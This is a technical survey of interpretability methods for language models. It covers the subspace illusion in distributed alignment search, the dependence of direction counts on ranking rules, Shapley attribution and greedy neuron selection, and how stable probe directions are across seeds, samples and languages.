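Arora and colleagues compared methods for finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks, measuring how far a swap moved the log odds from the original answer to the other prompt's answer. In Pythia-6.9B, the average was 9.95 for DAS, 3.42 for a linear probe's direction and 0.01 for a random one. But the power of DAS is also a problem, because it could make the model produce arbitrary outputs that had nothing to do with the grammar.

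When Arora and colleagues adjusted the scores for performance on an arbitrary mapping, DAS scored 2.48 and the probe 3.79. The probe scored higher than DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters, although for those models they reported the better of two probes. Part of DAS's advantage before the adjustment evidently came from what its training could impose on the model.

### The subspace illusion

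Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how a swap can create an effect the model doesn't normally have. In a minimal case, the activation has two entries. The first holds the value of a property, −1 or +1, but is "disconnected" because no later layer uses it. The second is "dormant" because it is always 0, though changing it would affect later layers.

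We can also swap along the direction halfway between the two axes, (1, 1)/√2, from a prompt with activation (1, 0) into one with activation (−1, 0). Their values along this direction differ by √2, so the swap adds √2 times the direction, which is (1, 1), and the result is (0, 1). The second entry has changed from 0 to 1, and the later layers respond as though the model had been using it all along. Swapping either entry alone would have no effect, because nothing reads the first and the second is the same in both prompts.

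Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a small network. It takes a number x, computes h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third entry carries the signal, the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Replacing h₃ with its value for another input x′ changes the output to x′. Replacing instead the component of h along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that doesn't involve h₃, gives ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is again x′.

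They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Anna". Successfully swapping the information about which name came first makes the model prefer "Tom". They trained DAS directions in the residual stream after layer 8 and inside that layer's MLP, a block that expands an activation to 3,072 entries and then compresses it to 768. The compression discards at least 2,304 dimensions, which leaves a lot of room for disconnected directions.

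In the table, a drop of 100 percent would mean that the model no longer preferred the correct name on average.

| What they swapped | Drop in preference for the correct name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part that the compression reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

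Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues left out the part of the direction that the compression discards. They argue that leaving out this part should have made little difference if the direction carried the signal by itself. They accept the direction in the residual stream as genuine because further tests of the mechanism supported it, and they consider residual-stream swaps less prone to the illusion.

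### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that real activations will usually vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction can also include a part that those weights ignore. Even h₃ in the small network has such a part. Removing it turns (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this shortened vector has only 20 percent of the original effect, so h₃ would count as an illusion by that test.

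However, the 20 percent figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length one. Wu and colleagues claim in a footnote that rescaling it would make matters worse for h₃, but the swap then transfers the whole answer. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the rescaled swap gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Their broader objection still holds, because the supposedly illusory direction also passes the rescaled test. The output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), so only that part of either direction can remain, and the test can't distinguish them in this network.

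Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They regard changing 4 percent of answers as a failure to find anything, because the model gets over 90 percent of these sentences right. A drop in preference can look large without changing any answer. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference drops by about half, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with effects this large could together change the answer.

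In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction is bound to overfit, and say researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on others. The objection seems right, and it applies to any learned subspace. But testing on held-out examples can't rule out the illusion, since the swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 works for every x and x′.

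The two sides disagree less than the word "illusion" suggests. Both found a single direction in GPT-2's residual stream that changed 70 percent or more of the answers, and both found almost no effect in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the roles in their small network are artificial, because rotating its coordinates can give the illusory direction the role of h₃. They mainly disagree about whether a route that normal inputs never activate should count as part of how the model works. I don't think it should if the goal is to explain how the model produces its usual answers.

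### What a projection can add

Keeping only some directions has the same problem. If x averages zero in the small network, μ is also zero. Keeping only the part of h along (1, 1, 0)/√2 then changes the activation to (x/2, x/2, 0), and the output is 2 × x/2 = x. This output is correct, even though the projection has deleted h₃, the only entry that normally carries the signal. Deleting the direction instead leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is 0.

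| Test | Output using h₃ | Output using (1, 1, 0)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in the value from x′ | x′ | x′ |
| Keep only this direction | x | x |
| Delete only this direction | 0 | 0 |

A direction can therefore appear both sufficient and necessary without overlapping the one that normally carries the signal. The last two rows are not independent evidence here, because the network is linear and the outputs from keeping and from deleting a direction always add up to x. Language models are not linear, and the two tests can disagree in them, but the tests may still be less independent than they look.

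A projection can do this because it moves values between directions as well as deleting them. Projecting (x, 0) onto a direction at an angle θ to the first axis gives (x cos²θ, x cos θ sin θ). The second entry, which was 0, now contains up to half of x, reaching that maximum at 45 degrees. Half of x is sufficient if later layers respond strongly enough to that entry, as in the small network, where the weight of 2 exactly makes up for the halving.

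Even a low-rank subspace gives the search a lot of freedom. Choosing a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes k(d − k) independent numbers, which for two directions in Qwen3-8B is 2 × 4,094 = 8,188. The held-out phrasings and made-up words are good evidence that Kean and Boix-Adsera's search did not simply memorise its prompts, but they don't show that the later layers receive the answer by their usual route.

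Starting the search within the top principal components makes it less likely to find a dormant direction, since activations hardly vary along dormant directions, but the search can still move outside those components. Comparing projected activations with normal ones would check for dormant directions directly. In the small network, the comparison would reveal the problem, because h₂ is always 0 on normal inputs but x/2 after the projection.

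### Is it still the same model?

Projecting the activations at layer 22 onto only two directions leaves Qwen's weights unchanged, but the model then can't recall a list of words or predict ordinary text properly. Its later layers also receive activations unlike those in training. This experiment can show that the later layers are able to judge an argument from two values per token. Showing that they normally do so also requires evidence from activations closer to the ones the model usually produces.

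Deleting the two directions helps here because it leaves the other 4,094 alone and most other tasks still work. DAS-style swaps between real prompts would also help, since every swapped value comes from a real activation, though the combination may still be unusual. A control like Arora and colleagues' would test whether the search is flexible enough to produce arbitrary answers too. If a rank-2 projection could be trained just as easily to make Qwen give such answers to the same arguments, preserving the correct answers would be much less impressive.

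## How much does the answer depend on the order in which directions are counted?

Kean and Boix-Adsera search for a new subspace at every rank. It takes less compute to rank a fixed set of directions once and then keep or delete the top k. Which directions are in the top k depends on the ranking rule, so a different rule can give a different count for the same model and behaviour.

Suppose one direction accounts for 90 percent of a behaviour and nine others share the remaining 10 percent. If the important direction has the seventh-highest variance, a researcher who adds directions in order of variance needs seven to explain at least 90 percent of the behaviour. A researcher who adds them in order of their effect on the behaviour needs only one.

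### Common ways to rank directions

Ranking directions by variance is easiest, because principal component analysis already lists them in that order. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) defines a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it, so a ranking by variance leaves out the sensitivity. In a Mistral model, the 128 directions with the highest variance overlapped by only 4 percent with the 128 that best linked a middle layer to the last one. By a common measure of overlap, two random sets of 128 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3 percent.

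A direction's variance is a better guide to its effect on the output in some models than in others. Quemy found that changing GPT-2's activations along the eight highest-variance directions moved the output only about a fifth as much as changing them along eight random ones. In three models with more evenly spread variance, ranking by variance and ranking by effect on the output gave roughly the same subspaces. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) found that the two rankings matched in a Gemma model but not in a Llama model.

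Researchers can also rank the entries of an activation, often called neurons, by the size of their weights in a trained linear probe. This requires training only one probe, but the weights depend partly on the scale of each neuron's values. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) suspect that rankings by weight are also sensitive to correlations between neurons and to the penalty used in training.

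Greedy selection measures performance directly. It starts with the direction that works best alone, then repeatedly adds whichever one improves the result most.

Another option is to delete each direction separately and rank them by the damage. The reverse test starts with a run that researchers have deliberately corrupted and restores one part at a time. The two tests can give different results. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applied both to whole attention and MLP blocks. For each of the two most important attention blocks, corrupting the block did much more damage than restoring it alone could repair.

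### When directions share information

These rules disagree most when directions carry overlapping information. Let y = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The variance of y is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, and its covariance with either input is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. A linear regression on one input explains 1.8²/3.6 = 90 percent of the variance in y. A regression on both explains all of it, so the input entered first is credited with 90 percent and the other with the remaining 10 percent, even though the two are interchangeable in the formula. *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes this as a "first come first serve system".

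*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines a variable's marginal importance as how much it improves on a constant guess, and its conditional importance as how much it adds once all the other variables are in use. In this example, each input has a marginal importance of 90 percent and a conditional importance of 10 percent. The marginal figures add up to 180 percent and the conditional ones to 20 percent, so neither set splits the total between the two inputs.

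The Shapley value removes the dependence on order by averaging each input's contribution over every possible order. If each of two inputs explains 90 percent when counted first and 10 percent when counted second, each gets (90 + 10)/2 = 50 percent. That is the 10 percent that only it can explain, plus half of the 80 percent that either can. The Shapley value comes from game theory, but *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) traces its use in regression to a 1980 book by Lindeman and colleagues, who averaged over orders without calling the result a Shapley value.

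A language model's later layers stay fixed after a deletion. If they compute x₁ + x₂ and we set x₂ to its average of 0, the output is x₁. The error is x₂, which has a variance of 1, so the output explains 1 − 1/3.6 = 72 percent of the variance in y. Without refitting, the first input to enter therefore gets 72 percent and the other gets 28, though the average over both orders is still 50. A study should state whether anything was retrained after each deletion.

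The table compares this example, with refitting, to two simpler cases, one where either of two directions is enough to produce the behaviour and one where both are needed. The retention count is the number of directions that must be kept to preserve 90 percent of the performance, and the removal count is the number that must be removed to destroy 90 percent of it.

| Case | Performance with one kept | Loss with one deleted | Average over orders | Retention count | Removal count |
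|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated inputs | 90% | 10% | 50% each | 1 | 2 |
| Either is enough | 100% | 0% | 50% each | 1 | 2 |
| Both are needed | 0% | 100% | 50% each | 2 | 1 |

When either of two directions is enough to produce a behaviour, deleting them one at a time makes both look useless. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) notes that earlier importance measures give two perfectly redundant variables a score of zero. The Shapley value gives both the same positive score. However, it also gives each direction 50 percent when the behaviour needs both, so it can't distinguish redundant directions from jointly necessary ones.

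Averaging over orders can also inflate a count. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) shows that when an outcome depends on one variable with many perfect copies, the Shapley value splits the credit equally among them. With 100 copies, each gets 1 percent. Someone who added up these shares until they reached 90 percent would report 90 directions, although any one of them predicts the outcome as well as all 100.

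### Greedy selection with a Gaussian probe

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues wanted to find the k neurons that best predict a grammatical property such as tense. Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Greedy selection takes much less computation, but with an ordinary probe it still takes 768 training runs to choose the first of BERT's 768 neurons, 767 to choose the second, and so on. Choosing 50 neurons would take over 37,000 runs for a single property.

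They avoided this by modelling the activations for each value of the property as a Gaussian distribution.

1. For each value, such as past or present tense, estimate the average activation and the covariance matrix over all 768 neurons.
2. To evaluate a set of neurons, keep only their entries in the averages and covariance matrices. For a Gaussian distribution, these entries fully describe the smaller set, so there is no need to fit anything again.
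3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each value for words outside the training set, and score the neurons by the log-probability of the correct values.
4. Add the neuron that gives the highest score, and repeat until there are 50.

They applied this to 36 languages and found that most properties needed about 35 neurons in the last layer of multilingual BERT and about 10 in fastText, an older set of word embeddings. These numbers mark where adding neurons brought diminishing returns, not where a fixed threshold was reached. They also count neurons, and neuron counts can be much higher than direction counts.

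The Gaussian assumption is a weakness because real activations often have other shapes, and adding a neuron can make the probe worse. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues reported the best result so far, so their curve never falls. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) instead trains one probe to work with any subset of neurons.

Greedy selection can miss a good combination of neurons even with a perfect probe. Let y have variance 1, and let n and e be independent noise with standard deviations of 3 and 1. Suppose three neurons have the values A = y + n, B = n and C = y + e. Alone, C explains 50 percent of the variance in y, A explains 10 percent and B explains none, so greedy selection picks C first. A and B together explain all of it, because A − B = y.

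Greedy selection starts with C, then adds A, which raises the total only to 53 percent, and then B, which raises it to 100. It returns a count of three when two neurons are enough. No single ranking can put both the best neuron and the best pair first, because the best neuron is C and the best pair doesn't include it.

### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Researchers usually judge a ranking by training a probe on its top k neurons, often the same kind of probe that produced the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the two by testing every ranking with two different probes. They used three ranking methods:

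- Linear, which ranks neurons by the average size of their weights in a linear probe.
- Gaussian, which is Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' greedy selection.
- Probeless, which ranks neurons by how much their average values differ between, say, past-tense and present-tense words. It doesn't train a probe.

They also reversed each ranking and added a random one, for a total of seven. They tried all seven with both the linear and the Gaussian probe on 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in multilingual BERT.

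In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own. In other cases the Gaussian probe failed to model the activations and did worse than a linear probe that used a random or reversed ranking. The Gaussian probe was also less selective, which suggests that memorising words explains part of its high accuracy.

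On small sets of neurons, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. One likely reason is that a linear probe's weights reflect what each neuron adds when all 767 others are present, which matters less when the probe can use only a few. The linear probe's own ranking worked better on larger sets. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the Gaussian ranking falls behind there because greedy selection misses more combinations as the set grows, and because it misses informative neurons whose values aren't Gaussian.

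They then tested whether BERT uses the neurons that each method ranks highly. They shifted the top neurons towards their average values for a different tense, number or gender, with larger shifts for higher-ranked neurons. A shift succeeded if the model predicted the same word in a different form, such as "made" instead of "makes". The table shows the results for English tense in layer 2, at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping much.

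| Ranking | Neurons shifted | Words changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 30 | 38% |
| Linear | 60 | 39% |
| Gaussian | 150 | 26% |

The number of neurons "for tense" in this layer is therefore 30, 60 or 150, depending on the ranking. The Gaussian ranking, which was best for probing small sets, needed the most neurons and had the least success. The rankings also determined how far each neuron's activation moved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing different neurons.

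Deleting neurons gave very different results. Antverg and Belinkov could usually set about 400 of layer 2's 768 neurons to zero without affecting the output, whichever ranking they used. Sometimes deleting neurons from the bottom of a ranking even worked better than deleting them from the top.

### Do ranking methods agree with each other?

In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared six methods of ranking neurons on BERT and two related models. They argued that probe accuracy is a poor way to compare rankings, because a probe can learn the task from almost any neurons and may do better with rankings that come from similar probes. So they scored each method by how closely its top neurons matched a consensus of the other methods. The score is the number of neurons that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either.

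The table shows some of their results for parts of speech in BERT. Lasso and ridge rank neurons by their weights in linear probes with different penalties. Lasso pushes most weights to zero, while ridge spreads weight across correlated neurons. IoU ranks neurons by how often their high values coincide with the property.

| Ranking | Accuracy with 30 neurons | Accuracy with 100 neurons | Agreement with consensus |
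|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 92% | 96% | 0.53 |
| Lasso | 93% | 96% | 0.47 |
| IoU | 91% | 95% | 0.37 |
| Ridge | 95% | 98% | 0.36 |
| Random | 81% | 92% | 0.02 |

Ridge has the highest accuracy but the lowest agreement of the four methods. A hundred random neurons also give 92 percent accuracy, so high accuracy with 100 chosen neurons is weak evidence that the ranking used to choose them is good.

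Some methods agree substantially. Probeless shared up to 66 percent of its top neurons with a method that combines the lasso and ridge penalties. The Gaussian ranking was the outlier, with an agreement score of only 0.17, and Fan and colleagues see this as a reason to investigate it further.

Two methods can choose different neurons even if both work as intended, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a ranking is bad. If two neurons carry the same information, Probeless gives both a high rank because it scores each neuron separately. Greedy selection takes one, and adding the other then gains little. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods could dominate the vote, and three of their six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalties.

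### When the top component misses the property

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, give a clear example of a useful direction that isn't ranked first. They gave Llama-2-7b pairs of texts that differ in whether they assert or deny something, such as the same question followed by "yes" or "no". They subtracted one activation in each pair from the other, found the principal components of the differences, and tested how well each component alone could classify texts as true or false.

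They did this at two positions, the token that gives the answer and the full stop after it. The table shows accuracy in layer 16 on nine datasets, where guessing would get about 50 percent.

| Dataset | Answer token, top component | Full stop, top component | Full stop, best of top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| comparisons | 100% | 56% | 94% (fourth) |
| cities | 99% | 51% | 97% (second) |
| amazon | 94% | 53% | 92% (second) |
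| sp_en_trans | 98% | 99% | 99% (top) |
| imdb | 87% | 87% | 87% (top) |
| ent_bank | 82% | 86% | 86% (top) |
| snli | 77% | 81% | 81% (top) |
| rte | 49% | 58% | 66% (second) |
| copa | 54% | 49% | 65% (fifth) |

On the comparisons dataset, a researcher who added components in order would need one at the answer token but probably four at the full stop. A single component reaches 94 percent at the full stop, so the higher count doesn't mean that truth takes up four times as many directions there. The same problem affects the cities and amazon datasets, but not the four below them in the table.

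Schouten and Bloem think the top component fails in these three cases because it has high variance overall, whether or not it separates true from false. They tried another rule, which selects directions where the differences within pairs vary much more than the activations themselves. Its top direction was 93 percent accurate at the full stop on comparisons, 99 percent on cities and 93 percent on amazon.

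A better ranking rule didn't solve the problem on copa, a dataset about causes and effects. At the answer token, the top direction under the new rule appeared to represent whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The next direction predicted truth with 70 percent accuracy. The pairs in this dataset often differ in sentiment as well as truth, so the top direction can represent a real difference between the texts other than the one researchers want to count.

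### Reporting a count that depends on order

The simplest remedy is to publish the whole curve of performance against k under several rankings, including a random one. The differences between the curves show how much the count depends on the ranking. Researchers should also use the same probe for every curve, and preferably repeat the comparison with a second probe, as Antverg and Belinkov did.

When there is enough compute, it's better to run a new fit for each k than to extend a ranked list. Kean and Boix-Adsera do this for retention, and fitting rank-limited probes does the same for decoding. In the example with neurons A, B and C, a new search at k = 2 would find A and B, even though the best choice at k = 1 was C. Separate fits also provide a check on the search, because a higher-rank probe can always match a lower-rank one. If the higher-rank probe has a worse training loss, its training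 has failed.

Averaging over orders is useful for dividing credit among directions, but less useful for counting them. It also takes a lot of computation, because p directions form 2ᵖ subsets, which is over a million for 20 directions. Researchers can instead average over a random sample of orders and report the sampling error. They should also report how well each direction performs alone and how much performance drops when only that direction is deleted, to distinguish directions that duplicate others from those that are needed but work only in combination.

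Every study also needs to state its stopping rule. Two common choices are to stop when performance reaches a threshold or when the next direction adds too little. With greedy selection from A, B and C, performance is 50 percent with one direction, 53 percent with two and 100 percent with three. A 90 percent threshold therefore gives a count of three. A rule that stops when the gain falls below five points gives a count of one and misses half of what the neurons could explain. If performance can fall as directions are added, the rule should also specify whether performance only has to reach the threshold once or must stay above it for every larger k tested.

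## How much does the answer change with the seed, the sample and the coordinate system?

Researchers who agree on a ranking and a stopping rule can still get different counts from the same model, because their runs may use different random seeds for the search, different prompts or a different token. Two runs may also return the same count but different directions, which readers can't tell from a report that gives only the count, k.

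### Five things that can change between runs

- The optimiser's seed sets the starting point of a fit and the order in which it goes through the examples.
- The data split decides which of the collected examples train a probe and which test it.
- The prompt sample is the collection itself. A new split reuses the same texts, so it can't show what would happen with texts on other topics.
- The token position is where researchers read the activation. They may take the last token or average over all tokens, which is called mean pooling.
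- The model's own training seed fixes its initial weights and the order of its training data. Changing it means training the model again.

Papers often use one "seed" for several random choices. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the seed controlled the train/test split, the assignment of questions to cross-validation folds and the sampling of the model's answers. The AUROC of probes for correctness had a standard deviation across seeds below 0.02 in 10 of 11 models. When probes for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B were applied to a different dataset, the standard deviation was about 0.20, and we can't tell from that number alone which of the three choices was responsible.

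*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) retrained 864 probes on the same stored activations and reproduced every accuracy exactly. Repeating a fit with everything held fixed rules out some bugs, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with another seed or sample.

Changing the seed can have no effect on the result or a large one. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) trained probes for syntax with three seeds each. Accuracy was 62.5 percent with every seed for one Llama model, but 60.4, 47.9 and 62.5 percent for Gemma-4 E4B Base. All the accuracies in the comparison are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of 48 items. If so, the Gemma scores differ by at most seven items.

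A small difference like this can change a count. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) used distributed alignment search to find a subspace that controls which of two values a Qwen model reports. Switching at least 90 percent of the answers took one direction with some seeds and two with others, and full control took two to four. With one seed, a single direction switched 88.3 percent. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 60 prompts, on which 88.3 percent is 53 successes, so one more success would have lowered this seed's count from two to one. A search that gets stuck, as Kean and Boix-Adsera's did from random starts in Qwen, can change a count far more.

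The model's own training seed is the hardest to study because few people can afford to train a large model twice. Two independently trained models also have no shared coordinate system. Entry 12 in one doesn't correspond to entry 12 in the other, so we have to align the two spaces before we can use cosines to compare their directions. We can compare the number of directions in each model without aligning the spaces.

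Fine-tuned copies of one model usually stay in similar coordinates. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fine-tuned a model to play 30 different personas and trained a new truth probe on each copy. The new probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original probe. The direction therefore survived fine-tuning, but all the probes used the same training statements, so this result doesn't show whether it would survive a new sample.

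### How to compare two subspaces

The cosine compares single directions, so it can mislead when k is larger than one. For example, two runs could find the same plane but describe it with different axes. Principal angles avoid this problem because they depend only on the subspaces.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives the standard definition of the principal angles between two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until k angles are known. In practice, this requires no search, because if the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the angles.

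*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through an example with two planes in three dimensions. One contains the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the other contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1/2, √3/2). With these directions as the columns of U and V, UᵀV has 1 and 1/2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the angles are 0° for the direction the planes share and 60° for the other.

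A common summary is the average squared cosine:

overlap = (1/k) Σ cos²θᵢ = (1/k) ‖UᵀV‖²

where ‖UᵀV‖² is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. For two random subspaces, *Keep It CALM* (2026) gives its expected value as k/d. This follows because a random k-dimensional subspace captures, on average, a share k/d of any vector's squared length.

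The two planes in the example have an overlap of (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625. This is slightly below the average for random planes in three dimensions, which is 2/3 because any two of them share a line. In 4,096 dimensions, the random average for k = 2 is about 0.0005, so 0.625 would be strong agreement.

In high dimensions, however, subspaces can very easily overlap more than random ones do. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) fitted a four-dimensional subspace for a model's persona in each of several domains, such as medicine and code. Subspaces from different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, 657 times the random value of 4/5,120. But this looks ordinary beside the overlaps across the same domains for writing style (0.801) and topic (0.455). An overlap of 0.513 also means that about half of each subspace, in squared length, lies outside the other.

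Some studies average the cosines or the angles instead, and the results aren't interchangeable. The two planes have an average cosine of 0.75 and an average angle of 30°. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a random baseline of about 88.7° for small subspaces in roughly 4,000 dimensions, so even an average of 80° can be far from chance there.

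Comparing subspaces of different rank also requires choosing how to normalize the overlap score. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) divides the overlap by the smaller rank. The score is therefore 1 whenever the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one, even if one run finds two directions and another finds eight. A study should therefore report the number of directions found in each run along with the overlap.

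### The same rank in a different place

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a fixed count can hide. The prompts described a walk across a grid whose squares were named after fruits. The model had to work out the grid from the walk and then say which fruit was two steps to the right. Some prompts began with solved examples that used other fruits.

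Rank-2 probes were trained on Qwen3-4B-Base to predict which squares were neighbours, and the analysis was repeated with five seeds. The table gives each layer's lowest and highest results on a 4 × 4 grid.

| Layer | AUROC, no examples | AUROC, 16 examples | Overlap, none and 16 | Overlap, 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.63–0.86 | 0.92–0.99 |
| 20 | 0.78–0.78 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.29–0.44 | 0.79–0.87 |
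| 36 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.74–0.74 | 0.16–0.27 | 0.87–0.90 |

Adding 16 examples to the prompt hardly changed how well two directions could recover the grid, but it moved most of the subspace at layer 36. The probes with 16 and 32 examples overlapped by almost 0.9, so noise in the fits probably doesn't explain the low overlap with the no-example probe. Probes that share a seed may also share a starting point, which would make these overlaps somewhat higher than those of fully independent fits. At layer 4, changing only the seed gave overlaps from 0.63 to 0.86, while AUROC changed by less than 0.03.

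### Accurate probes with unstable directions

The probes for rhetorical questions from Twitter and Reddit pointed in quite different directions, and the same can happen with two halves of one dataset. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) studied 100 requests that conflict mildly with the values developers usually train into models, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B answered 58 and asked for clarification on the other 42. Jalal-Kamali split the requests in half and used each half to find a direction that separates answering from asking for clarification.

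The difference between the average activations separated the requests in the opposite half with an AUROC of 0.89 in one split and 0.96 in the other. A ridge regression, which penalises large weights, scored 0.96 and 0.91. Both methods averaged about 0.93, but the two difference-of-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, and the two ridge directions only 0.29.

The angle between the directions found in the two halves of the data matters to anyone who plans to delete one, because the deletion removes a share of the other's squared length equal to the squared cosine of that angle. Deleting the ridge direction from one half would remove only 8 percent of the other's squared length, compared with 67 percent for the difference of means. When Jalal-Kamali deleted the difference of means at every layer, requests for clarification fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one split and from 23 to 5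 in the other. Both methods find one direction in each half, as they always do for a yes-or-no property.

Ridge is less stable here, probably because it also corrects for correlations between the entries of an activation. Fifty examples are too few to estimate the correlations among 8,192 entries well. A stronger penalty weakens this correction and moves the ridge direction towards the difference of means, so the gap between the two methods depends on the penalty.

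Resampling can make directions look steadier than they are. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained probes with 2,049 parameters on 32 pairs of texts. It then drew 32 pairs with replacement 200 times, retrained the probe each time, and called the original direction stable if its average cosine with the retrained directions exceeded 0.8. Each resample reuses many of the original pairs, so the retrained directions share noise with the original, which can raise the cosine.

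A calculation for the difference of means shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the n difference vectors are pure noise, all of the same length and nearly perpendicular to one another. Resampling omits some vectors and repeats others, which doubles the expected squared length of the average but leaves its dot product with the original average about equal to the original's squared length. The cosine is therefore about 1/√2, or 0.71, even with no signal. By the same reasoning, a resampling cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.28 between averages from separate halves of the data. A resampling cosine of 0.8 is therefore a much weaker standard than it appears, though the exact figures would differ for probes.

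### Three languages, two ways to read the tokens

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) used split-half agreement as their main measure in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. They collected 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics in each of English, Hausa and Yoruba, with one pleased and one annoyed message in each pair. They ran the messages through three Gemma 4 models and AfroLlama, and kept the choice of layer separate from the final measurement.

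1. Use ten topics to choose the layer where directions agree best, excluding layers where the sentiment direction is too similar to a direction for sentence length.
2. Divide the other fifteen topics into groups of seven and eight. All four pairs on a topic stay together, so that a shared topic can't inflate the agreement.
3. In each group, average the differences between pleased and annoyed activations, and scale the result to length one.
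4. Take the cosine between the two directions, and average it over 100 random divisions.

With last-token activations, agreement was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Said and colleagues repeated the analysis with twenty different choices of the ten topics used to select the layer. Agreement was highest in English, followed by Hausa and then Yoruba, in all 77 comparisons that had a usable layer for every language. With mean pooling, the order was the same in 56 of 65 comparisons. The comparisons reuse the same messages and models, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of separate experiments would be.

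The ranking varied less than the values. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in English, agreement under mean pooling was 0.47 with the original choice of topics, but the median over all twenty choices was 0.72. The original choice gave the lowest value of the twenty, which could easily happen to anyone who tried only one.

A probe can still predict sentiment when the direction is close to arbitrary. In Yoruba, the smallest Gemma model had an agreement of only 0.10, yet a probe at the same layer classified 62.5 percent of new messages correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Said and colleagues also compared the difference of means with the weights of logistic probes. The difference of means agreed better across halves in all 23 cases they could test. In the smallest Gemma model in English, it scored 0.86 and the probe weights scored 0.52. They had chosen the layers to suit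 the difference of means, which favours it somewhat, but Jalal-Kamali's result is consistent with theirs.

High agreement between the halves isn't enough to show that a direction represents sentiment, either. Without the check on sentence length, the procedure would have chosen layer 2 of AfroLlama for Yoruba with mean pooling. Directions from the two halves agreed there at 0.94 because both tracked sentence length. The sentiment direction had a cosine of 0.997 with the direction for length.

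### Parallel analysis

All these comparisons keep the model's coordinates fixed. Parallel analysis, which keeps the principal components that explain more variance than the corresponding components of shuffled data, can give a different count when only the coordinates change.

1. Put the activations in a table with one row per token and one column per entry. Subtract each column's average and find the variances along the principal components.
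2. Shuffle every column separately. Each column keeps its values, but any relation between columns disappears except by chance.
3. Find the variances along the principal components of the shuffled table. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say, 50 times.
4. For the largest variance, the second largest and so on, take the 95th percentile of the shuffled results as a threshold.
5. Starting from the top, keep each component whose real variance exceeds its threshold, and stop at the first failure.

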